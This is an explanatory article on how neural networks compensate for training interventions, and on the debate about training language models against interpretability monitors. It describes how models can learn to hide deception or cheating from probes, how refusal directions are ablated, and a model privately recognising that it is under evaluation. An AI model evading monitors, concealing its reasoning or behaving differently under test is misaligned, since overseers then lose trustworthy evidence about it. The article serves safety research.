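# Do neural networks learn to compensate for interventions applied during training?

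## What it means for a network to compensate

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training sets these values. Ordinarily, a training algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs and changes the weights slightly to bring the two closer, repeating this many thousands of times. Researchers sometimes make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the network's inputs, internal activity, structure or training signal during this process. For example, they may switch off parts of the network, add something to its internal activity, corrupt its inputs, or penalise it for a property they measure inside it. They may do this to make the network more robust, to avoid an undesirable trait, or to study how the network works.

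The training algorithm keeps running during the intervention, so it adjusts the network to reduce any loss of performance the intervention causes, as it would any other error. *Compensation* is any change in a network that reduces the effect an intervention would otherwise have on its performance. It can be harmless, and some methods rely on it. In other cases it defeats the purpose of the intervention. For example, a developer might penalise internal signs of deception in a language model to make it deceive less. The penalty fails if the model deceives as often as before but no longer shows those signs.

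### Gradient descent

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a network as a set of learned parameters that implement an algorithm, which transforms input data into an output through a series of internal steps. The intermediate values, called *activations*, differ from one input to the next, while the weights change only in training. Many interventions act on activations, but any adjustment the network learns in response must be a change to its weights.

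Training needs a single number for how badly the network is doing, the *loss*, for instance the squared difference between output and target. Each step of *gradient descent* begins with a forward pass, in which the network processes a small batch of examples and incurs some loss. A backward pass then works out the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Every weight then moves a short distance against its own gradient. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, write such an update, for a batch of m examples, in essentially this form:

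Θ ← Θ − (α/m) Σᵢ ∂ℓ(xᵢ, Θ)/∂Θ

Here Θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss on one example, and α for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

The gradient descent update rule has no term for where an error came from. If a researcher adds noise to the tenth layer, the backward pass runs through the noisy network, and the weights change to reduce the noisy network's loss. When several changes to the weights would each lower the loss, gradient descent moves furthest along those that lower it most steeply, whether or not they are the remedy the designer had in mind.

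### The residual stream

Much of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each one. Attention layers, whose several heads move information from one token's vector to another's, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. The running sum is the *residual stream*, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the token's initial vector plus the output of every layer so far.

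Because the residual stream is a sum, a transformer can cancel an unwanted addition without any new machinery if a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do delete information by reading a value and writing out its negative. The sum also lets any component's output influence any component downstream, including ones several layers away (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026), and if one component stops contributing, others can contribute more.

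### Ablation, steering vectors and probes

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output with zero, with an average, or with its output on another input. If a behaviour disappears after ablation, the component probably mattered. If the behaviour survives, we can conclude less, because the component may have been idle or other parts may have compensated for its loss. Later layers of a trained network sometimes compensate within a single run, with no further training, which is called *self-repair*. However, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* demonstrates that common interventions often push activations away from their natural values, so a behaviour may disappear partly because later layers are receiving input unlike any in training.

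Ablation can also target a direction instead of a component. Many concepts and behaviours correspond, roughly, to a direction in the space of activations, and Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, describe the usual way to find one. They run the model on prompts that elicit a behaviour and on prompts that do not, average the activations in each set, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the difference to length one. Call the result d. A researcher can then do either of these things to an activation vector h:

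- steer: h′ = h + d (or h − d, to suppress the behaviour)
- ablate the direction: h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

The quantity dᵀh is the amount of d in h, so the lower formula removes all of d from h, however much there was. Steering adds the same fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, whatever h contains. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes steering vectors mainly as amplifiers of capabilities a model already has. This is a fair description of their use on a finished model, but when one is added during training, the weights can change in response.

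A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's activations without changing them. It is often just a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, and researchers train it on labelled examples to recognise a property such as deception. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations in the activations, not causes. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but the network may not use it.

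### Three kinds of intervention

Interventions during training differ in where they enter, and this settles which tests are possible afterwards.

Some interventions change the forward pass. For example, in *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) added a vector εv, where ε sets the strength, to the activations at one layer of a language model throughout fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), then removed the vector at the end. Other examples are ablating a component throughout training and switching off a random selection of units at each step.

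Other interventions change the inputs but not the network's computation. A researcher might blur the images in a training set, or alter them slightly to cause mistakes. For language models, whose input is text, Grant and colleagues also studied *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to each training example that elicits an unwanted trait. They remove the instruction when they test the model.

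The remaining kind of intervention is a penalty or reward based on a measurement. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to turn a tweet into a vector from which one classifier predicted the tweet's sentiment. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race from the same vector, while the encoder was adjusted to make the adversary fail. The adversary was the *monitor*, meaning whatever does the measuring. This was *direct pressure* because gradients passed through the monitor into the activations. Under *indirect pressure*, a monitor scores what the model does, or the activations or written reasoning (*chain of thought*) that accompany it, and training only makes outputs with better scores more likely, without passing gradients through the monitor.

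A steering vector or a blurred image changes what the network computes, so a researcher can remove it and see how the outputs change. A penalty changes only which weights training produces. Removing the penalty after training leaves every output unchanged, so removal can't test what the penalty has done.

### The possible outcomes

| Outcome | What has happened in training | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
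| Intended change | The behaviour or property itself changed | The change outlasts the intervention, no other path carries the old behaviour, and a fresh measurement agrees |
| Absorbed | The weights shifted so as to cancel the intervention | Remove the intervention: the opposite shift appears |
| Routed around | The network does the same job through a path that the intervention does not touch | Look for another path: ablating it stops the behaviour |
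| Obfuscated | The unwanted behaviour stayed, but the measurement used against it no longer shows it | Apply a fresh measurement that played no part in training: it still finds the behaviour |
| Lasting damage | The network ended up worse at its task | Remove the intervention and train further without it: the deficit remains |

These can occur together and in degrees, and real cases are seldom pure.

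### Absorption

Suppose a network has one hidden value, h = x + c, and outputs 2h. The target is 2x, and training can change only c. With c = 0, every output is correct. A researcher then adds 3 to h on every training step. The output becomes 2(x + c + 3), so the error is 2(c + 3) and the squared loss is 4(c + 3)². The gradient with respect to c is 8(c + 3), which is positive as long as c is above −3, so gradient descent lowers c. At a learning rate of 0.05, each step removes 40% of the remaining distance, so c goes from 0 to −1.2, then −1.92, then −2.35, and settles at −3. The outputs are then correct again, and the loss is back to zero, as it was before the intervention. When the researcher stops adding 3, h equals x − 3 and every output is 6 too low.

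Something similar shows up in a language model. Grant and colleagues measured the gradient at the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, and asked how far gradient descent would move those activations along a given vector v. Along a random direction it would hardly move them at all. Once the researchers added a random vector to the forward pass, though, the gradient pushed back along that vector. The meaning of the vector was irrelevant to this effect. The chain rule gives the reason:

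dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨∇L at hₜ, v⟩

The left side is how fast the loss L rises as the vector gets stronger. The right side is the gradient along v, summed over the token positions t at which the vector enters. If strengthening the vector would raise the loss, gradient descent on the activations must push against the vector, on balance across those positions. The same identity holds trivially in the toy network, because the 3 and c are added together and so have the same gradient.

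Grant and colleagues also examined the model after removing the vector. They had fine-tuned it on malicious answers while adding a vector for an "evil" persona, a procedure known as *preventative steering*, which is meant to remove the need for the weights to learn the trait. Without the vector, the model's activations lay 7.0 units lower along the persona direction than those of the original model. The activations of a model fine-tuned on the same answers with no vector lay 5.7 units higher than the original's. The downward shift indicates absorption. Absorption does not account for the whole effect on behaviour, because the protection weakened but did not vanish when the researchers deleted the gradient's component along the persona direction.

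This kind of cancellation depends on each step changing the error that the next step responds to. Ioffe and Szegedy describe a case where this doesn't happen. A layer adds a learned bias b to its input and then subtracts the average activation over the training data, but the gradient ignores that this average depends on b. When a step raises b, the average rises by the same amount, so the subtraction, a fixed operation, cancels the training update and leaves the output and the loss unchanged. The next step raises b again, and b grows without limit. They fixed this by making the normalisation part of the network, so that the gradient runs through it.

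### Routing around

A different toy network has two paths to its output, which is their sum a + b, and the target is 1. A researcher penalises path a with strength λ. Path b carries no deliberate penalty but has some cost μ of its own, perhaps because it is a clumsier way to do the job. Training minimises

(a + b − 1)² + λa² + μb²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives λa = μb = 1 − a − b, and hence

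a = μ/(λ + μ + λμ), b = λ/(λ + μ + λμ)

Without the penalty (λ = 0), the network uses only path a, so a = 1 and b = 0. Now let λ = 1. If the alternative path is easy to use (μ = 0.1), a falls to 0.08, b rises to 0.83, and the total is still 0.92. If it is hard to use (μ = 10), a is 0.48, b is 0.05, and the total drops to 0.52. The same penalty is therefore evaded when μ is low and effective when μ is high. A heavier penalty does not help much when μ is low, because the total approaches 1/(1 + μ) as λ grows without limit. That limit is 0.91 for μ = 0.1 and 0.09 for μ = 10.

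Ablation reveals the detour. When path b has a low penalty, deleting path a barely changes the output, while deleting path b reduces it from 0.92 to 0.08. Removing the intervention can be misleading, however. Suppose the researcher had cut path a during training by multiplying its contribution by zero, with no penalties on either path. Path a would receive no gradient and keep its old value of 1, b would grow to 1, and restoring a would give an output of 2. That overshoot resembles absorption, but b can do the original job alone, whereas the c = −3 in the earlier example is useful only for offsetting the disturbance.

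Glass and colleagues in effect tested absorption against routing around in five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote an ablation of the "refusal" direction permanently into the weights (in full for three models, partially for the other two), and the average share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 90% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, of which an estimated 0.1% were refusals, brought the share back up to 61% and, by their measure, removed 69% of the ablation's effect. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, whereas the weights would have moved back towards their old values if gradient descent had simply undone it.

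This is good evidence against reversal but weaker evidence for any particular detour. Glass and colleagues did not trace how refusals returned, or ablate the direction a second time to see whether the recovered refusals still depended on it. They also made their edit before training, so nothing held the direction at zero while the weights changed. Recovery was not automatic either. After reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scored the answers and the signal in favour of refusing was sparser, the ablation lost only 2% of its effect, although the training data also differed.

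### Obfuscation

The arithmetic of the two paths also applies to obfuscation, if a is what a monitor reads and a + b is the behaviour. In the case where compensation is easy, the monitor's reading falls by 92% but the behaviour falls by only 8%, so anyone who looked only at the reading would conclude that the intervention had worked.

Elazar and Goldberg's experiment shows how a new measurement can reveal this. Their data contained equal numbers from each racial group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After adversarial training, the adversary predicted race from the encoder's vectors with only 49.0% accuracy, so the information seemed to be gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of identical design on the same vectors. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The adversary had therefore failed because the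 encoder was trained against it, not because the vectors contained no information about race. A new classifier had reached 64.5% on an encoder trained without an adversary, so adversarial training did remove more than half of the excess over guessing, which was the intended change, while the rest was obfuscation.

A fresh measurement can show that a property is still present, but a null result means only that this measurement didn't find it. A more flexible classifier might. Researchers call a monitor *held-out* when they keep it out of training so that it can still test the result.

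### Lasting damage

Sometimes a network fails to compensate during the intervention and cannot recover afterward. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained image classifiers on pictures blurred by shrinking them from 32×32 to 8×8 pixels and enlarging them again. They then switched to the sharp pictures for another 160 epochs (passes through the data). Networks that had trained on blurred pictures for more than the first 40 to 60 epochs ended up much less accurate than a network trained only on sharp pictures for 160 epochs, with up to three times the error.

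The harm a disturbance does is hard to predict from how drastic it looks. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or shuffled labels recovered almost fully, and replacing the pictures with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network learns nothing about natural images from noise, while from blurred pictures it wrongly learns that images have no fine detail. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduces the phenomenon in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and traces it mainly to network depth and the structure of the data.

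Whether the damage lasts depends on the training that follows. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) replicated the damage with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% per epoch, to about a twentieth of its original value after 100 epochs. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when training switched to sharp pictures almost closed the gap. Damage that survives one course of further training may therefore be repaired by another with a higher learning rate. This result doesn't show that the shrinking rate caused the damage, since Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant rate.

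## The case for keeping monitors out of training

Elazar and Goldberg discovered that their encoder still carried information about race because they trained a second classifier and compared it with the adversary. A developer who has trained a model against every available monitor has no monitor left for such a comparison. For this reason, several writers on AI safety want developers to use tools that read a model's internals only to test the trained model, not to train it.

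Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the problem in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He imagines a detector of unaligned thoughts, meaning internal processing that serves goals the developers do not want, and a developer who trains the system to set it off less often. He writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because some of that training will make the system's thoughts more aligned, but some will make its unaligned thoughts harder to detect.

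In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, proposed a rule against using monitors in training: "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability techniques" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). Under his rule, developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique for examining that method. Developers use that technique to learn that a model is misbehaving. If they train on it, he argues, the model learns to defeat it, and they lose track "in exactly the ways you most need to know what is going on". Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the rule is completely right for language models as developers now train them, but he defends a different design, in which the reward does not directly change the part of the system that the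 monitor reads.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a narrower objection. Engineers who train an image classifier hold some pictures out of training to test the network on, because it can memorise its training pictures and still fail on new ones. Kokotajlo wants the same safeguard for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intended, and says "we need interpretability tools to be our held-out test set". He insists that developers have a test and never train on it, or on anything remotely similar to it, but they could still train on other measures.

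### How a monitor loses its value

Monitors make mistakes. A probe for deception detects a pattern that accompanied deception in its labelled examples, but deception could also come with other patterns, which the probe would give a low score. A network can therefore lower its score by deceiving less, or by deceiving with activations that the probe does not detect.

*The Story So Far* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical developer who wants a model to ignore race in hiring decisions. The developer finds the model's internal concept of race and punishes the model for using it. The model can evade the punishment by rotating the concept to a different direction in its activations or by spreading it out. Training still rewards the model for completing its tasks, so a concept that helps with those tasks is worth keeping in some form.

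Training against a monitor rewards both evading it and behaving better, and it may reward evasion more. Suppose a coding model earns 10 points for passing every test, which it can do by cheating, while honest attempts earn 7 on average. If a monitor subtracts 6 points whenever it detects cheating, detected cheating earns 4. The model can then raise its reward from 4 to an average of 7 by working honestly, or to 10 by cheating undetected. Which it learns also depends on how easily training can find each behaviour.

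Training can teach a system to evade a monitor even if no gradient passes through the monitor. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* describes a system with two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the alarm. If the system happens to try the undetected plan, it earns more reward, and training makes that plan more frequent. A plan that only partly avoids detection may also earn slightly more reward, in which case training can move towards full concealment in small steps.

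After a model is trained against a monitor, a clean reading from that monitor is weaker evidence of alignment. It counts as evidence only if aligned models produce it more often than misaligned ones, and training has taught both kinds to produce it. This also makes the method hard to improve by trial and error. If a developer changes the training recipe and the monitor's score falls, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the model deceives less or the monitor has stopped working.

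According to MIRI's list, developers can't rely on behaviour to catch the difference in the most capable systems, because an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive them. If that is right, internals are the main independent evidence about such a system. But Yudkowsky doesn't expect a monitor to keep us safe by itself, since learning that one model is planning to kill us doesn't tell us how to build a stronger one that isn't.

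### Discarding a model or training it to pass

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott suggests that a developer who detects misalignment in a model could discard the model, train another by a different method, and repeat this until one passes the test. He was answering the view that the developer can only pause AI development or train against the detector.

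In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which lead to a misaligned model, and a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the loss. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that every misaligned model that fails is close in weight space to a misaligned model that passes. In that case, the penalty would probably just make the misalignment undetectable, leaving the chance that the final model is aligned at 10%. The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% figure is a judgement about where gradient descent would go.

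He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence into French, and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say the sentence in French. The first person to walk past uses a chatbot to translate it, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

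In a less extreme example, a developer carries out 1,000 training runs, 200 of which produce misaligned models. The detector flags 180 of the misaligned models (90%) and 80 of the 800 aligned ones (10%). The developer can discard the flagged models or train them until they pass. Suppose the developer trains them, and half of the 180 misaligned models become aligned while the other half learn to pass without becoming aligned.

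| What the developer does | Models kept | Misaligned models among them | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Discards flagged models | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Trains flagged models until they pass | 1,000 | 110 | 11% |

Training against the detector does help here, since it nearly halves the number of misaligned models. Discarding helps much more, but the developer then needs 1.35 runs on average to get one acceptable model, and would need more than five with MacDermott's numbers.

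The result depends mostly on the assumption that half of the caught models merely learn to pass. Call that fraction q. After training, the misaligned share is

0.02 + 0.18q

If q = 1, as when the test is very easy to circumvent, the share returns to 20%. If q = 0, the share is 2%, slightly better than discarding the caught models. The two strategies tie when q is about 0.04, so with a detector this good, training against it is the worse choice unless at least about 96% of the caught models really reform.

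### Discarding as a form of selection

MacDermott's 50% figure depends on each training run being an independent draw. A reader objected in a comment on *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that the draws are probably correlated, because either alignment is easy and many of the ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. MacDermott agreed that his strategy matters only where some ideas work and others fail.

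This can greatly change the chance that a passing model is misaligned. Suppose the detector is the same, but there is an 80% chance that all of a developer's methods work and a 20% chance that none do. If the first model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is 2.7%, as before. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel and the chance is 20% again. After three failures and then a pass, it is 95%, because three failures in a row are much more likely if no method works. A developer who continues until a model passes will end up with a misaligned model 20% of the time, as if there had been no detector. To avoid this, developers would have to count failures as evidence against their methods, and sometimes give up.

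Discarding flagged models also favours whatever the detector misses. The 20 misaligned models that survived in the example all went unflagged. If the detector missed them for some consistent reason, running it again will not find them, and if the developer builds the next generation from the survivors, it may miss misalignment in that generation too. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues similarly, by analogy with natural selection, that repeatedly catching misbehaviour and retraining produces hidden misbehaviour. It still accepts training on interpretability tools, provided that developers do no capabilities training during or after it and run their safety evaluations on a copy of the model saved beforehand.

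This selection is weak compared with gradient descent. Keeping 74% of the models is less selective than keeping half, and it can only choose among models trained without the detector. A penalty acts throughout training and can produce models that would not otherwise have arisen. The difference is smaller in practice because, as MacDermott notes, engineers use the validation scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and usually want the highest score they can get. This can overfit a model to the validation data, but in ordinary machine learning that is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data.

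### What developers could lose

The more useful a monitor is, the more is lost by spoiling it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into English. It consists of two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards them for accurate reconstruction. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, but they grew more informative during training on all three Claude models tested.

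When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this. Auditors who read only the output could have missed these cases. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so such cases affect how far auditors can trust the other test results.

Anthropic's interpretability team now wants its methods to help catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in training and in deployment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that activation monitors have become more urgent because the team worries that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought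 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, activation monitors will matter more in a few years than they do today, and any damage to them would be more serious.

The damage might not be permanent. The modules that translate activations are trained networks, so a developer could train new ones on the altered model. That would restore the monitor if the information remained in a form the new modules could decode.

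### The size of the risk

The argument for keeping monitors out of training shows that evasion is possible and that training may reward it, but not how often evasion happens, which is the quantity q in the example. In the earlier toy network with two paths, the answer depended on how hard the alternative path was to use. Elazar and Goldberg's adversarial training had both of the effects Yudkowsky describes, and the intended one was somewhat larger. But they trained a small encoder for tweets, so their results don't give a value of q for a language model that deceives its users.

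The case for keeping a detector out of training is weaker when the detector is poor. Suppose the detector in the example catches only 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 30% of aligned ones. Discarding flagged models now leaves 12.5% misaligned, and training against the detector does better if q is below about 0.38, whereas before q had to be below 0.04. But a poor detector is probably easier to fool, which would raise q. MacDermott accepts that discarding may achieve little. If only 1% of models are aligned and they pass the test twice as often as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

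Mowshowitz's line between outputs and internals also has a problem, because MIRI's list includes the same objection to outputs, that a system can earn a high reward by deceiving the people who rate it. Developers train on outputs anyway, since they have to train on something, so the fact that a measure can be fooled is not enough to rule it out. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment. It argues that some of these are more useful in training and others when kept out of it, and that what developers leave out determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

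Kokotajlo's version of the argument avoids this objection because it requires only that some good test stay out of training. Defenders of training on internals mostly accept that condition and argue about how to meet it. His requirement that the test be unlike anything used in training is harder to meet. Suppose a second detector, with the same error rates as the first, tests the 1,000 models from the example, of which 110 are misaligned after training against the first detector. If the second detector's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, 1.4% of the models left after discarding those it flags are misaligned. If the 90 models that learned to fool the first detector also fool the second, the figure is 10.3%, only slightly below the 11% before the test.

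## The case for using internals in training under conditions

Kokotajlo's condition is that developers must keep some good test out of training, but it doesn't specify which measures they may train on. In 2026 several researchers argued that these could include measures of a model's internals. They accept Yudkowsky's point that training against a monitor partly teaches the model to evade it. But they think the amount of evasion depends on how developers use the monitor's readings in training, and that experiments can show which uses are safe.

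### Nanda's case for the research

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made this case in February 2026 in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He includes any use of internals during training, such as putting a probe's score into the loss or the reward, adding a steering vector, or removing a concept's direction. He considers this a normal part of safety research because he, the research organisation FAR and fellows at Anthropic have all worked on it. He doesn't know whether using internals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out.

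Using internals in training is attractive because they may reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model gave an honest answer only because it recognised a test.

Nanda also argues that all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs and forbid it for internals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the debate, adds that developers already train models on the ratings of AI judges, and that the resulting models mostly behave well. But the survey notes that John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objects even to training on ratings of outputs. One can be consistent by rejecting both kinds of training, so we can't tell from consistency alone whether training on internals is safe.

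Nanda argues more specifically that gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. If a model can do well at its task only by defeating an intervention, the intervention has to withstand everything training can do to it. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that alternative is to learn. In the earlier toy network, an easily learned alternative was a problem because it did the unwanted job, but here the alternative is the behaviour the developer wants.

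He therefore expects these methods to work best when the training data fit more than one lesson. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area might learn to be malicious in general or only to give bad answers in that area. If the general lesson is blocked, the model can still fit the data by learning the narrow one. Nanda reports that concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted directions from the activations during fine-tuning, seems to work somewhat for this.

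Nanda is more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe, say every 100 steps. If the probe is fixed, a model may move a concept to a direction that the probe doesn't read, but a new probe can probably find it after training. Repeated retraining penalises each new direction in turn, which could eventually leave the concept in a form that no probe can read. Unfortunately, he adds, retraining would probably also make the method more effective. One commenter saw no reason for the extra worry, because a model that has moved a concept from one readable direction to another will probably do the same again. Nanda replied that each round adds to the pressure against the concept being readable at all.

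### What the critics objected to

Nanda was responding partly to criticism of Goodfire, a startup that develops interpretability tools. One commenter said he had mischaracterised this criticism, and that the critics objected to Goodfire's supposed plan to sell frontier AI companies help with training on internals, which could spoil the held-out test. Nanda said he would be surprised if that were the plan. There are only about five such companies, and he doubted any would pay more than $25 million for something its own staff could rediscover. Someone asked in reply where else Goodfire's investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits to come from. Nanda admitted he was somewhat confused about this too.

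Technical difficulty is also a weak safeguard. Nanda had argued that frontier companies' training systems are so highly optimised that adding internals would be a "massive pain", but commenters disputed this. A developer could let the model write its answer, run a probe on the activations, and add the score to the reward. One commenter thought this would take a few days to build. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", though he still expected companies to avoid it unless the gains were significant. Commenters also pointed out that some reward models in ordinary reinforcement learning are much like probes on the last layer.

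Another commenter thought companies should have to show that a method doesn't cause obfuscation, but expected that in practice they would adopt any useful method until someone else showed that it does. Nanda thought outside researchers could easily test this. But he would also want evidence that the method had failed at its job or that the tool it broke was important, and he doubted that interpretability had yet proved useful as a test. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which revealed the model's unspoken awareness of being tested, counts against that doubt.

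### Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires

Byrnes would relax Mowshowitz's rule for today's language models only if interpretability became so good that no problematic thought could escape detection, which he considers a long shot. His alternative, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, is modeled on the human brain. People can feel distress just because they believe a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to particular activity within a learned model of the world, and so works like an interpretability tool whose output feeds into the reward. In his account, this reward changes what people want but does not directly change what they believe.

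The design has two parts that learn separately. The belief part represents the world and possible plans, and learns by predicting what will happen. The desire part gives each plan a score, which in Byrnes's simplified model is a weighted sum of the activations in the belief part. Call those activations z, and let p(z) be a monitor's reading, which is high for deception. A simple version would work like this:

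1. The belief part, with weights θ, represents a plan as z.
2. The desire part, with weights w, gives the plan the score w·z. The system carries out plans with high scores.
3. The monitor reads z and lowers the reward to R = r − λp(z), where r is the reward for the task and λ sets the size of the penalty.
4. The desire part adjusts w to bring its score closer to R.
5. The belief part adjusts θ only to reduce its prediction error, E.

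The two updates are

w ← w + β(R − w·z)z

θ ← θ − α ∂E/∂θ

where α and β are learning rates. The monitor's reading affects the update to w, through R, but is absent from the update to θ. If a deceptive plan sets off the monitor, the system comes to value the plan less, and that step doesn't change how the belief part represents the plan. By contrast, if gradient descent adjusted θ to raise R, the second update would gain the term −αλ ∂p(z)/∂θ, which pushes the activations towards whatever the monitor fails to recognise. Byrnes's phrase for the difference is "The loop doesn't close".

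Byrnes still expects indirect failures. If the belief part already contains a deceptive plan that the monitor misses, the desire part will learn to favour it. Desires also affect what the system does and attends to, and so what its belief part learns from. He thinks that many autistic adults learned in childhood to avoid cues, such as eye contact, that set off overwhelming innate reactions. They can still understand that someone is angry, but the understanding no longer triggers the reaction. In the same way, an AI could have an accurate belief that its monitor doesn't detect. Byrnes claims only that the approach is not obviously doomed.

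It would also be hard to apply to language models, which don't store beliefs and desires in separate places. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which limits the weights a training signal can change, so that the monitor's reading would affect only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that such weights may not exist, and that building a model to have them could make it less capable.

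### How often an unflagged answer is honest

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), by the LessWrong user williawa, makes a more hopeful case for language models, on the grounds that reinforcement learning selects among things a model already does. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of a model's first 32 attempts at a task as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. If gradients passed through the probe instead, training could lower the probe's score by slightly rotating one direction in the activations, which is much easier than removing the mechanisms that produce the cheating.

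This is a good argument about the start of training, but rare cheats can spread. Suppose 1 in 50 unflagged attempts is a cheat the probe missed, and missed cheats earn more reward than honest work. If each round of training raises the odds of a missed cheat relative to honest work by 10%, the two become equally common after about 41 rounds. With a probe ten times as good, which misses a cheat in only 1 in 500 unflagged attempts, this takes about 65 rounds. A better probe delays the takeover, but to prevent it developers must make honest work earn at least as much reward as missed cheats or limit how far the model can move from its starting point. The post acknowledges that its reasoning would probably fail against a superintelligence actively working out how to subvert the probe.

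In the comments, williawa ranked four arrangements from worst to best by how much they reduce bad behaviour relative to how much they harm the monitor. The table lists them in that order, with the main way each could still fail.

| How the reading enters training | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Gradients pass through the probe | Training shifts the activations so that the probe misses the behaviour |
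| The probe's score enters the reward | The model learns outputs that the probe misses, and its activations may change along with them |
| The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, and its score enters the reward | The model learns to write text that misleads the probe on the copy |
| The reward changes desires but not beliefs | The system comes to favour plans that the monitor already misses |

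### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants to influence what a model learns from each training example. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), co-founder Thomas McGrath describes current training as guesswork in which developers choose data, train a model, see what it has learned, and try again. He would rather look at what the model is about to learn from an example and let it learn only what developers want.

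His illustration is a text that does basic arithmetic in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire separates the two lessons with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, or features, of which only a few are active at a time. For feature i, with direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ at each of T tokens, the calculation is

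aᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(t) ⟨dᵢ, ∇L at hₜ⟩

This measures how strongly the example pushes the model along that feature. Labels on the features show which pushes concern arithmetic and which concern pirates. The same text also pushed the model towards encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". McGrath imagines another language model reading lists of these pushes throughout training and using written principles to choose what the model being trained should learn.

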